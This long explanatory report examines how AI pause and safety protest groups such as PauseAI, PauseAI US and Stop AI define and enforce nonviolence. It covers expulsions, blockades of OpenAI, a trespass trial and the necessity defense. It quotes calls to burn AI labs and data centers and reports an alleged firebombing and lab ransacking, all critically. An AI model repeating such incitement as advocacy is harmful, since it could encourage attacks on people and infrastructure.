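# How AI Safety and Pause Movements Reject Violence: Rules, Expulsions, Public Statements and Their Credibility

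## The groups and thinkers who have rejected violence

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The usual argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. If such a system pursues goals that differ from ours and people can no longer switch it off, everyone might die as a side effect. Morgan (2026) retells the standard example, philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine ordered to make as many paperclips as possible, even if that means eliminating people. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, though the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who take the risk seriously get asked about violence because, if a few companies might be about to kill eight billion people, burning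 a laboratory can seem a minor harm by comparison, at least to someone reasoning alone and in a hurry. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of these groups, who thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalize young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, notes a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

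In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the May 2023 statement, hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement but quickly parted ways with him. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the split came after it emerged that Sherman had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger.

### The organizations

For a long time, hardly anyone outside the field had reason to ask whether people worried about AI rejected violence, because those people mostly worked out of sight in labs, government offices and think tanks. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the turn to protests and hunger strikes came in roughly the past two years.

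The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is by far the oldest of the organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, started it in 2000 under another name, and for most of its history it worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. It has since given up hope of finishing this work in time, and now uses books, articles and treaty proposals to argue for an international halt. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Yudkowsky's best-known short piece, a March 2023 article in TIME, predicted that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die."

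The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, produced the other famous text of that month. Its open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 1,000 people signed, Elon Musk among them. Neither text asked readers to go and stand outside an office, but some readers drew that conclusion. Alistair, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, set Yudkowsky's prediction next to FLI's demand and then listed what direct action toward it might look like, from pickets to walkouts by AI developers, with most of the examples borrowed from British climate protest. (Direct action means protest that interferes with the thing opposed, such as blocking an office door, instead of only speaking against it.)

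PauseAI took its name from the letter. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. A handful of people came to its first protest, which, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group wants an international treaty that would halt training of the strongest general-purpose models "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. PauseAI adopted the current wording of this demand in about September 2025, when it dropped the word "temporary" because some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short. Its methods are lawful marches, letters to politicians, meetings with them and training for volunteers.

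Maxime Fournes has been chief executive of PauseAI since a change of leadership in December 2025, and Meindertsma chairs the board. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Fournes counted more than fifteen national groups in mid-2026 and around two hundred volunteer applications a month, on a total budget of less than $600,000 since 2023. In February 2026 hundreds of people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in a protest that PauseAI organized with groups concerned about present-day harms from AI. A founding director of the Australian chapter, commenting under Fournes's post, guessed that about half of the people who join care much more about other grievances than about extinction.

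Goldman reported in April 2026 that FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI announced the grant in September 2025, and it paid for the group's first round of serious hiring. FLI is rich only by comparison. A reply under Fournes's post put its 2024 spending at $17 million, and Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026) show total assets of about $5.7 million at the end of that year. FLI also funds the publisher of Transformer, whose guide to these groups discloses this. Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would last until October 2026. The shortage seems to extend beyond PauseAI. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field.

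PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, and the shared name often causes trouble. Holly Elmore, who has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, leads it from Berkeley. According to PauseAI's website, PauseAI US was registered as a California nonprofit on January 24, 2024. It had three employees in mid-2026, including Elmore, and focuses on local volunteer groups and lobbying Congress.

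It is not entirely clear how PauseAI and PauseAI US relate now. They have different leaders and raise their own money, and Fournes's post describes PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach." But PauseAI's undated *About Us* page still lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, and PauseAI says that even the national groups within its federation typically have their own legal entities. These chapters sign up to common documents and use the name under a license that the global body can revoke, but it is unclear whether PauseAI US has such a license. A critic commenting on Fournes's post complained that PauseAI was leaving out the two groups' close early ties, and PauseAI's staff replied that Fournes would address the history after returning from leave. Another commenter thought that, without a change of name, no disclaimer would stop the public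 from crediting or blaming each group for what the other does. That seems right, but a promise by one should not be read as a promise by the other. The difference came up in April 2026, when Elmore had to explain to reporters that the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had posted on the global body's public chat server and not in her group's own channels.

Stop AI protests through civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently, usually accepting arrest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. They had met through PauseAI, which did not allow the illegal protest they wanted to use. The group seeks a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental tasks). Members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices and chained doors shut. IBTimes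 UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported in August that Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organizers, had become the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, after locking OpenAI's doors.

Neither founder still belongs to Stop AI. The group says it removed both in 2025, while Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. As of April 2026, five people shared the leadership. Reichstadter could easily be mistaken for a member because he still protests at the same places as the group. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police handcuffed at least four people for blocking the entrance to its headquarters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) names Reichstadter as one of those arrested. Stop AI demonstrators stayed with their signs after the arrests.

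Stop AI has also been on bad terms with nearly everyone else on this list. In 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, and called a speaker who chairs Anthropic's oversight trust a murderer. The group has also criticized Yudkowsky on social media. Since late 2025 it has softened its tone somewhat and talked more about surveillance and lost jobs, and members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion have mentored it.

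Stop the AI Race is newer and looser. Its best-known organizer is Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, and its first large action seems to have been a march in San Francisco in March 2026. According to Futurism, nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, demanding that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly commit to pausing development and making similar demands of the other two companies. People from PauseAI and Stop AI joined them. Such marches have since become fairly common. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, covered one in July in which hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

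ControlAI lobbies legislators directly and holds no demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy, in 2023. Its main success by late 2025 was getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk, though the blimp it hired to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit may be better known. It cooperates with PauseAI in Britain and Germany. ControlAI, PauseAI and FLI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with trade unions and church leaders.

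Groups can discipline their members but not people who protest on their own, and some of the most visible protests belong to no group. In September 2025 Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic for 30 days, and Trazzi and a third man, Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. PauseAI said that it was not behind the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for the strikers. In a similar protest, Elliot Callender, who is 22, has been refusing food outside Anthropic since late November 2026. He demands that the company stop work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, lists other demands, including that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender has set eight conditions and would stop if Anthropic met any one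 of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

### Promises beforehand, denials afterwards

These groups have made two kinds of statement about violence, which people often confuse. A nonviolence commitment is a standing promise, made by a group or person before any incident, not to use or encourage violence. PauseAI's code of conduct contains one, and Stop AI's website included the line "Non-violent resistance is the only answer." A disavowal is a public statement, made after an act or threat, in which a group or person rejects it and denies supporting it. When OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025 over a feared attack by Kirchner, PauseAI US included a disavowal in its statement, saying that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded."

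Condemnations of an attack and standing commitments to nonviolence differ in strength as evidence. Almost any organization will condemn an attack, sincerely or not, because silence would frighten off donors and might bring the police. A condemnation alone is therefore weak evidence of a group's views. A commitment made when no reporter was asking is better evidence, since people can hold the group to it later and it may put off recruits who wanted rougher tactics. But such a commitment demands little of the group until someone has to enforce it. Many statements both respond to an attack and express a commitment. In its post after the April 2026 attack, Stop AI said that the suspect was never a member and that its present leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements."

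The other distinction is between principled and strategic nonviolence. Principled nonviolence means refusing violence because it is wrong, whether or not it would work, while strategic nonviolence means refusing it because it would fail or harm the cause. Writers on protest usually associate the first with Gandhi and Martin Luther King and the second with the political scientist Gene Sharp. But Gandhi and King were also shrewd tacticians, and most people who refuse violence probably have both kinds of reasons.

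Stop AI has given both practical and moral reasons for rejecting violence. Its website argued that "History has shown us that non-violent movements can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. At a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall at the end of 2025, a speaker prayed for the people who work at the AI companies and said, "We think their lives are sacred and important too." That belief doesn't depend on whether a blockade or a bomb would slow anyone down.

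Strategic and principled refusals of violence look identical from outside for as long as a person believes that violence would backfire. Someone whose refusal is purely strategic could drop it, without any change of values, on deciding that an attack would delay superintelligence. Despair about peaceful protest would not be enough, since violence might do even worse. Someone who refuses on principle would have to change their mind about right and wrong. The difference matters more in practice among people who think humanity may have only a few years left than among most campaigners.

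### Timeline

- **March 29, 2023:** TIME publishes Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs.
- **2024:** Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
- **November 21, 2025:** OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices after callers tell police that Kirchner has threatened to kill people there.
- **April 10, 2026:** An attacker tries to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.
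- **November 23, 2026:** Callender begins posting daily updates from the hunger strike outside Anthropic, which reaches its tenth day on December 2.

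## What the commitments count as violence

A promise of nonviolence depends on what the person making it means by "violence," and the groups that want to stop AI mostly haven't spelled that out. People disagree, for example, about whether damaging property is violence. The man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026 allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where, Goldman reported, he tried to shatter the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. According to the FBI's complaint, he was carrying a document in which he wrote about killing Altman. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors had overcharged a "property crime, at best," the news station KRDO reported. Few people would describe a firebomb at a family's home that way, though the attack injured nobody.

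The most obvious kind of harm at issue is injury to people. Another is property damage, including sabotage, which is deliberate damage meant to stop or slow an activity. Someone who makes a threat announces harm but has not yet done any. Intimidation and harassment can frighten someone without an explicit threat, for instance when a stranger keeps turning up outside their house.

### Which harms each group names

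PauseAI has written the most about what counts as violence. Protesters pledge under its *Protesters Code of Conduct* to avoid "any form of physical or verbal aggression" and to obey the law. Its *Code of Conduct*, which applies to all its events and online spaces, also bans stalking, deliberate intimidation and threats, including threats made by sharing someone's private information. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." None of these texts mentions property, nor does the page listing PauseAI's values.

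When OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025, PauseAI US categorically condemned "violence and threats of violence." *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post, collects this and other statements from that week. PauseAI US volunteers also sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and follow the law. Stop AI wrote the same week that it wished "no harm on anyone, including the people developing artificial superintelligence." After the April attack, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went a little further than Stop AI, rejecting "violence and intimidation of any kind" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

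The table shows which harms the three protest groups name in their texts.

| Group | Harm to people | Property damage | Threats | Intimidation or harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Yes | Not named, but its rule on obeying the law excludes it | Yes | Yes |
| PauseAI US | Yes | Not named, but its rule on obeying the law excludes it | Yes | Not named |
| Stop AI | Yes | Not named | Not named, though since April 2026 its promise extends to "statements" | Not named |

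### Whether damage to property counts

PauseAI counts property damage as violence, but neither of its codes says so. The definition became public in late 2025 through press coverage for which a reporter interviewed PauseAI's Maxime Fournes. Elmore, of PauseAI US, told Goldman that PauseAI's stance on violence "has always been incredibly clear." That is true of hurting people, but for property damage the clarity comes from the rule about obeying the law, since smashing someone else's window is a crime whether or not it is called violence.

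Stop AI breaks the law on purpose, so it can't rely on a rule against all illegal activity, and its definition of violence matters much more than PauseAI's. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has long warned about extinction risk, wrote just after the April attack that Stop AI counts attacks on property as violence. He assumed that PauseAI does too, but said the question hardly matters for PauseAI because it rejects all illegal activity.

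Stop AI's own documents don't confirm what Krueger wrote. In its Proposal, as it stood in September 2025, Stop AI promised that "We will never turn violent" and that it would condemn anyone who did something violent. The Proposal didn't define violence or mention property. The group also argued there that if human-level AI might arrive within a year or two, people have to do "everything possible, short of violence" to stop it. How much that allows depends on what counts as violence. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (October 2024), Remmelt Ellen, an organizer, described the group as non-violent and said it refused to work with any activist who had "other plans." Ellen treated a sit-in that blocked OpenAI's gate as peaceful, and didn't mention property either.

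Krueger may well be right, but for now outsiders have only his statement to rely on. He could have heard it from members or read it in something the group has since taken down. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these groups, reported in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that Stop AI had dropped some claims from its website and deleted a version of its Proposal. The protests that made the group known, mostly sit-ins and locked doors, also fit his account.

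Climate groups have also faced the question of whether a commitment to nonviolence covers property. Extinction Rebellion asks its activists to commit to nonviolence "physical and verbal" and to carry no weapons, but its *Rebel Agreement* has no line about property. Stop the Money Pipeline, a coalition that campaigns against the financing of fossil fuels, has people make a separate promise, "We will not destroy property," which applies whether or not they consider property destruction violence.

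### Krueger's case for the broad definition

Krueger accepts that hurting a person is importantly different from breaking a thing, but he prefers to call both violence, mainly because many other people already do. If the public thinks of smashing a window as violent, a movement that smashes windows will get a violent reputation, and arguing about definitions won't undo the damage. His example is "ecoterrorism." When he looked into what the so-called ecoterrorists had done, he found little besides arson and tree-spiking, yet those few acts were enough to bring the word into general use and make environmentalists look more extreme than they are. Researchers who study extremism also define "violence" broadly. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes two tracks of anti-technology violence: attacks on infrastructure and companies, and attacks on individuals who represent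 technology.

This is a good reason for a movement to avoid property damage. It is a weaker reason to call property damage violence, because a group could get the same benefit by forbidding each by name, as Stop the Money Pipeline does. Under the broad definition, though, a member who breaks something can't claim to have kept a promise of nonviolence.

Krueger also argues that attacks on property can escalate. The law commonly lets people use proportionate force to defend what they own, so someone who only means to damage a building may end up fighting whoever is guarding it. That seems right, but the same risk applies to blocking a doorway, which Stop AI regards as peaceful, because owners and police can also use some force to remove people who won't leave. If the chance of a forceful response made an act violent, many sit-ins would be violent too.

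His remaining reason is that attacks on property can hurt people directly. He mentions the fires set by activists associated with the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, and doubts that anyone can burn down a building without some risk to people. This argument is convincing for fire, but much less so for a cracked window in an empty building at night.

The narrow view reserves "violence" for harm to people. The best argument for it, which Krueger himself makes, is that we have no other word for that idea. If breaking a window also counts as violence, the word no longer separates what nearly everyone condemns from what many people would excuse in a good cause. Many writers on nonviolent action define it similarly, as action that does no physical harm to others. Some legal philosophers accept that limited, symbolic damage to property can be part of civil disobedience, but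 hold that attacks on people never can.

But the missing word may not be much of a problem, since Krueger writes "violence against property" and "violence against people" when he needs to tell them apart, and his meaning is clear. The narrow view also covers some attacks on property, at least if it includes recklessness as well as intent. Someone who sets fire to an office without knowing whether a cleaner is inside has then been violent toward a person, even if the office is empty. On that reading, the attack on Altman's home was also violence in the narrow sense, because of the risk to people rather than the damage to the house.

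### Five cases

Krueger makes an exception for graffiti. He thinks violence has to involve force, and that most people wouldn't call spray paint violent. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), two Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed the windows of Meta's New York offices with chalk in the summer of 2025, leaving messages such as "Zuck Loves Trump." That isn't violence under the narrow definition or Krueger's. It could be under a stricter version of the broad definition, in which any damage counts, if chalk damages a window. PauseAI's volunteers wouldn't be allowed to do it if it were illegal, whether or not it counted as violence.

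Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters wrecked a lab in September 2026 and left graffiti calling on the masses to "Burn the Data Centers." Wrecking the lab was violence on Krueger's definition, though perhaps not on the narrow one. The slogan has to be judged separately, because Krueger's exception covers the paint and not the message, and a call for arson would be just as bad on a leaflet.

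Neither definition of violence has much to do with whether an action is legal. In February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. They refused a police offer to let them continue protesting from the public sidewalk a few feet away, and officers then cited them and cut the chain. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* reports no injury and no damage to the building. In 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Despite the word "riot", the section of California's penal code behind the last charge also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning to leave. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial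 after blockading OpenAI HQ* described the charges as misdemeanors.

So the chained door wasn't violent on either definition, as long as people could get out. That condition is important. PauseAI US, explaining why it had never allowed such protests, complained specifically about "obstructing egress," and some writers on nonviolence count imprisonment as a form of violence. A chain on the only exit would confine everyone inside and could kill them in a fire. That would be violence in the narrow sense, without a scratch on the door. (Whether chaining doors is acceptable when it is safe is a separate question, and one on which PauseAI and Stop AI disagree.)

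Both definitions give the wrong result, or at least an incomplete one, for a threatening message, which can do real harm even if nobody uses force or breaks anything. During the November 2025 lockdown, OpenAI told its staff to take off their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo, though nobody had attacked them. This is why PauseAI and PauseAI US explicitly forbid threats, which seems better than stretching the word "violence" to cover them.

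Some messages are hard to classify. In September 2024 Reichstadter, then still in Stop AI, wrote in a post reproduced by Techdirt that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head." Reichstadter named no target and didn't say that anyone should or would do it, so the post may not strictly be a threat, but a developer could reasonably feel threatened by it. PauseAI's ban on verbal aggression would surely cover the post. The ban would probably also cover the Stop AI protester who called a conference speaker a murderer, which shows how much ordinary angry speech such a rule covers. Stop AI hasn't explained what nonviolence in "statements" means, so it is unclear how much of this it now forbids.

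A hunger strike counts as violence only if the definition is carelessly worded. During his strike outside Anthropic, Reichstadter took nothing but vitamins and electrolytes, which was certainly bad for him. A definition that covers harm to any person could include this, so the narrow view should specify harm to *others*. A striker who is prepared to die may put unfair pressure on the people inside the building, but they have no reason to fear for their own safety, and none of the groups' rules on violence or threats would apply.

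The two views differ most over damage to computing equipment. Krueger counts smashing a server as violence because it takes force, while the narrow view counts it only if someone is nearby or depends on the machine. An attacker can rarely be sure that nobody depends on it. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum post, warns that AI infrastructure is connected to hospitals and other services. In a similar case early in 2026, Vulkangruppe, a German group outside the AI safety movement, sabotaged power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity, according to GNET. Someone who holds the narrow view and objects to recklessly endangering people would therefore have to oppose most attacks on data centers as well.

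### How explicitly the groups reject sabotage

None of the three protest groups mentions sabotage in its codes or in its statements about the two incidents. PauseAI and PauseAI US still exclude it by requiring people to obey the law. Readers can only infer that Stop AI rejects sabotage, either from Krueger's account or by guessing that its members used "violent" to cover violence toward machines as well as people. That guess is reasonable, but a member under pressure could interpret the word differently.

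At least one person on a movement forum has listed sabotage as a possible tactic. A reply warned against disruptive protest in general, because a small minority might do something that most people in the movement had considered and thought harmful. The forum poster and John Sherman, who made a remark about burning down AI labs, were each giving a personal opinion, not announcing a group's policy. Stop AI could remove most of the doubt about its own policy by adopting the five words that Stop the Money Pipeline uses about property.

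## Nonviolence and obedience to the law

A promise to be nonviolent is different from a promise to obey the law, and people can keep either one while breaking the other. A guard who drags a trespasser off private land may be using force legally, while someone who blocks a doorway and refuses to move can commit a crime without hurting anybody. People who practice civil disobedience often welcome arrest and trial, which can help spread their message. Wynd Kaufmyn, the Stop AI organizer who went to jail for blocking OpenAI's door, guessed before her trial that she would get about 30 days, and told Gazetteer SF, "I'm willing to accept the consequences."

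PauseAI and PauseAI US promise to be nonviolent and obey the law. Stop AI, whose founders started it because they wanted to break the law, promises only to be nonviolent.

### How Stop AI's founders left

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had pushed for civil disobedience that would involve breaking the law. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. Morgan, who went hiking with Reichstadter, describes a gentler split, in which the two men bonded over tactics that PauseAI didn't allow and started a group that did. Both accounts can be true, since people who want to organize illegal sit-ins will soon leave or be removed from a group that forbids them.

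Reichstadter already had a long record of such protests. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and told his followers from there that "Civil resistance works." Kaufmyn, who taught at City College of San Francisco for some 40 years, had also protested for decades against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report on her jailing. She met the two founders at a demonstration in support of Palestine. People like these see getting arrested for a cause as an old and respectable tradition. That is probably less true of people who came to AI risk through technical research or policy work.

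Elmore and the founders disagreed about breaking the law. Neither account suggests that Kirchner or Reichstadter proposed hurting anyone at that stage. So the expulsion is good evidence that Elmore enforced the rule against lawbreaking, but it doesn't show that she had noticed anything dangerous about Kirchner, who allegedly assaulted a colleague in November 2025.

### The blockades and the arrests

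In 1973 the political scientist Gene Sharp published a catalogue of 198 methods of nonviolent action, sorted by how they work, regardless of whether they are legal. Marches, vigils and petitions are forms of protest and persuasion. In a boycott or a strike, people withdraw cooperation that their opponent needs. Sit-ins, obstruction, hunger strikes and deliberately seeking imprisonment are forms of what Sharp called nonviolent intervention, in which people interfere with a situation directly. PauseAI keeps almost entirely to protest and persuasion. Stop AI has also held vigils and joined marches, but it became known for intervention.

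Stop AI announced in advance that its members would sit in front of OpenAI's gate at noon on October 21, 2024, and block it until police arrested them. Once released, they would return and do the same again, until a judge held them in jail to await trial. At trial they would argue that the danger from AI justified the blockade. If they won, they hoped to be free to block AI offices and data centers for as long as they liked. One organizer had a more modest view, and expected a small group only to annoy OpenAI and draw public attention.

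They followed at least the early steps of the plan. Members blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. Some were already facing charges when they returned on February 22, 2025, to chain the front door of the company's headquarters. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would "put our bodies on the line," and Reichstadter fastened the chain. It was a Saturday, and KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest* notes that the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have held up much work on AI.

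Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with misdemeanors. All three readily admitted that they had blocked the doors. They wanted a trial for the publicity, and Stop AI said it would be the first time an ordinary jury was asked about the extinction threat from AI. In November 2025, a defense investigator walked onto a San Francisco stage during an event and handed Sam Altman a subpoena to testify.

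The plan for a joint trial soon failed. Kirchner missed a hearing on November 21, the day of the OpenAI lockdown, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. On December 4 Reichstadter went back to OpenAI's headquarters, although a judge had ordered him to stay away, and the police took him to the county jail. The court postponed the trial to late January and, according to Gazetteer SF, threw out Altman's subpoena in December.

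Kaufmyn became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced her conviction on June 9, 2026. The jury found her guilty on all four counts, but her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems. If so, three convictions stand. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports a 14-day sentence, of which she would serve seven days because of how California credits jail time. The judge also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn went to jail on August 14, 2026.

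The other two cases are less clear. Nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner by the time Kaufmyn's trial began. Reichstadter was still awaiting trial in February 2026, and the status of the charges against him since then is uncertain. He was free by November 19, when the police arrested him again, this time outside Anthropic.

### The necessity defense

The necessity defense is the claim that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater harm. A standard example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Reichstadter invoked it in February 2025 just before he locked the door, declaring a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat.

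California courts make this defense very hard for protesters to use. The defendant must have faced an emergency that threatened physical harm and had no legal alternative. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes how an appeal court applied this test on April 30, 2026, about six weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction. The case, *People v. Hsiung*, concerned a cofounder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, whose members had entered a chicken farm and a duck farm without permission. The activists had consulted lawyers beforehand, hired a veterinarian to assess the birds from video footage and trained teams of protesters. The court reasoned that this preparation undermined the claim that they had acted in an emergency. It also found no evidence that the defendant had tried California's official procedure for animal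 cruelty complaints.

Stop AI would have trouble passing the same test. It had publicized one of its blockades in advance and returned to the same company for months. On February 22 the police offered the protesters a lawful place to continue, and the office behind the chained door was closed. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she and her codefendants believed in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years." A court would surely say that a danger spread over three years leaves time to try legal remedies. The defendants could answer that legal remedies have failed so far. To win, they would also have to show that locking a door in San Francisco helped reduce the danger, which is hard to believe even for someone who accepts everything they say about AI.

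The *Hsiung* ruling creates a problem for civil disobedience generally, because the planning and training that make a blockade safer also weaken the protesters' claim to necessity. People who have rehearsed are less likely to panic or fight with a guard, but their preparation is evidence that they weren't acting in an emergency.

The court left activists a narrower defense. It reversed two of the convictions because the jury should have heard that the defendant sincerely, though wrongly, believed that necessity made his conduct legal. He had supporting opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor. Such a mistake can be a defense to trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges against Kaufmyn, but not to the simpler offense of refusing to leave private property, which carries up to six months in jail.

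Kaufmyn's lawyer intended to argue necessity, and the defense called Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness. ynet reported that the jury was not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law. This may be right, but neither the San Francisco District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF mentions whether the judge allowed the jurors to acquit on grounds of necessity. If the judge didn't, the verdict is very weak evidence of what the jurors thought about extinction risk. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans." An acquittal would have been good publicity, but it wouldn't have made later blockades legal, because one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next.

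### The case for staying within the law

Elmore's main concern is to keep her group from being associated with other people's extremism. She told Goldman that this is why the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. When Altman's home was attacked, she was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, which she called "democratic change through democratic means." A colleague's arrest could badly hurt this lobbying, because many members of Congress would hesitate to meet a group whose leaders are awaiting trial, though they face no political risk in meeting one that marches with a permit.

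Obeying the law also reassures outsiders, who can't know what activists intend. During a blockade, office workers and the police have to guess how far the protesters will go. Jenkins, announcing Kaufmyn's conviction, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end." That is a harsh description of a sit-in outside a closed office, but many people will hear about the protest in those terms. A group that never breaks the law gives prosecutors no occasion to describe it that way.

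A third argument is that a rule against all lawbreaking screens out dangerous people early. Organizers can't easily tell whether a recruit would ever turn violent, but they can tell when someone wants to chain a door shut, and can ask that person to leave before anything worse happens.

The evidence for these benefits is thin. Elmore removed two people under the rule. One of them, Kirchner, later allegedly turned to violence. The other, Reichstadter, has been getting arrested for years, apparently without attacking anyone, so removal under the rule is a poor predictor of violence. The rule also removed Kirchner only from PauseAI's circle, and he went on to found his own group, where Elmore had no say over him. The vetting of volunteers didn't cover PauseAI's public chat server, which the man accused of attacking Altman's home had joined about two years earlier. Elmore says the man went no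 further in the process of joining.

As for protecting the message, the rule gave Elmore something clear to tell reporters after that attack, but she still faced questions. Some of the harm to Stop AI's image probably had little to do with lawbreaking. One reader of the October 2024 announcement objected mainly to its claim that human-level AI had a more than 99% chance of causing extinction, which the reader thought would make the group look like cranks.

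### The case for disruption

Stop AI's supporters start from the size of the danger. "Imagine if you believed that," Kaufmyn said of her prediction about extinction, "what would you do?" David Krueger, the AI researcher who has written about the movement's definitions of violence, spoke at Stop AI's press conference before her trial. He compared the companies to people holding a gun to everyone's head while telling them to lie down and take it, and urged immediate nonviolent direct action. (Stop AI describes Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable, as loosely affiliated with it, so he probably knows its thinking better than most outsiders do.)

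A forum post, *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, presents direct action as the usual result of being ignored. In its account, researchers and campaigners raise the alarm, powerful interests ignore them, the campaigners turn to demonstrations, and when these also fail, some of them target the source of the harm directly. This seems a fair description of how many movements develop. However, the post's list of tactics includes "hacktivism" alongside strikes and sit-ins and counts property among the possible targets, so it would be a poor guide to where nonviolence ends.

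Others think the quieter approach has been too slow. Transformer quotes a report by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, that found AI advocacy mostly "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy." Waging Nonviolence (2025) offers Extinction Rebellion as a faster model. It credits the group's disruption of central London in the summer of 2019 with pushing climate change into the headlines and getting Parliament to adopt the language of "climate emergency." Parliament passed its motion on May 1, before the summer but shortly after the group's April blockades, which still fits the argument. But the motion was symbolic, and school strikes were drawing huge attention in the same months, so it is hard to say how much the blockades contributed.

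Stop AI also has far fewer people than Extinction Rebellion, though it says its success depends on numbers. About 20 people came to its press conference on the day Kaufmyn first appeared for trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Reichstadter had said that the blockades "have gotten attention around the world," but that better describes what happened afterwards. The subpoena made national news, British and Israeli outlets covered Kaufmyn's jail term, and Democracy Now! interviewed her from her cell for *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Her seven days in jail may well have brought Stop AI more publicity than months of sitting in front of doors. Sharp's followers would expect this, but publicity isn't the same as support, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed what it was doing.

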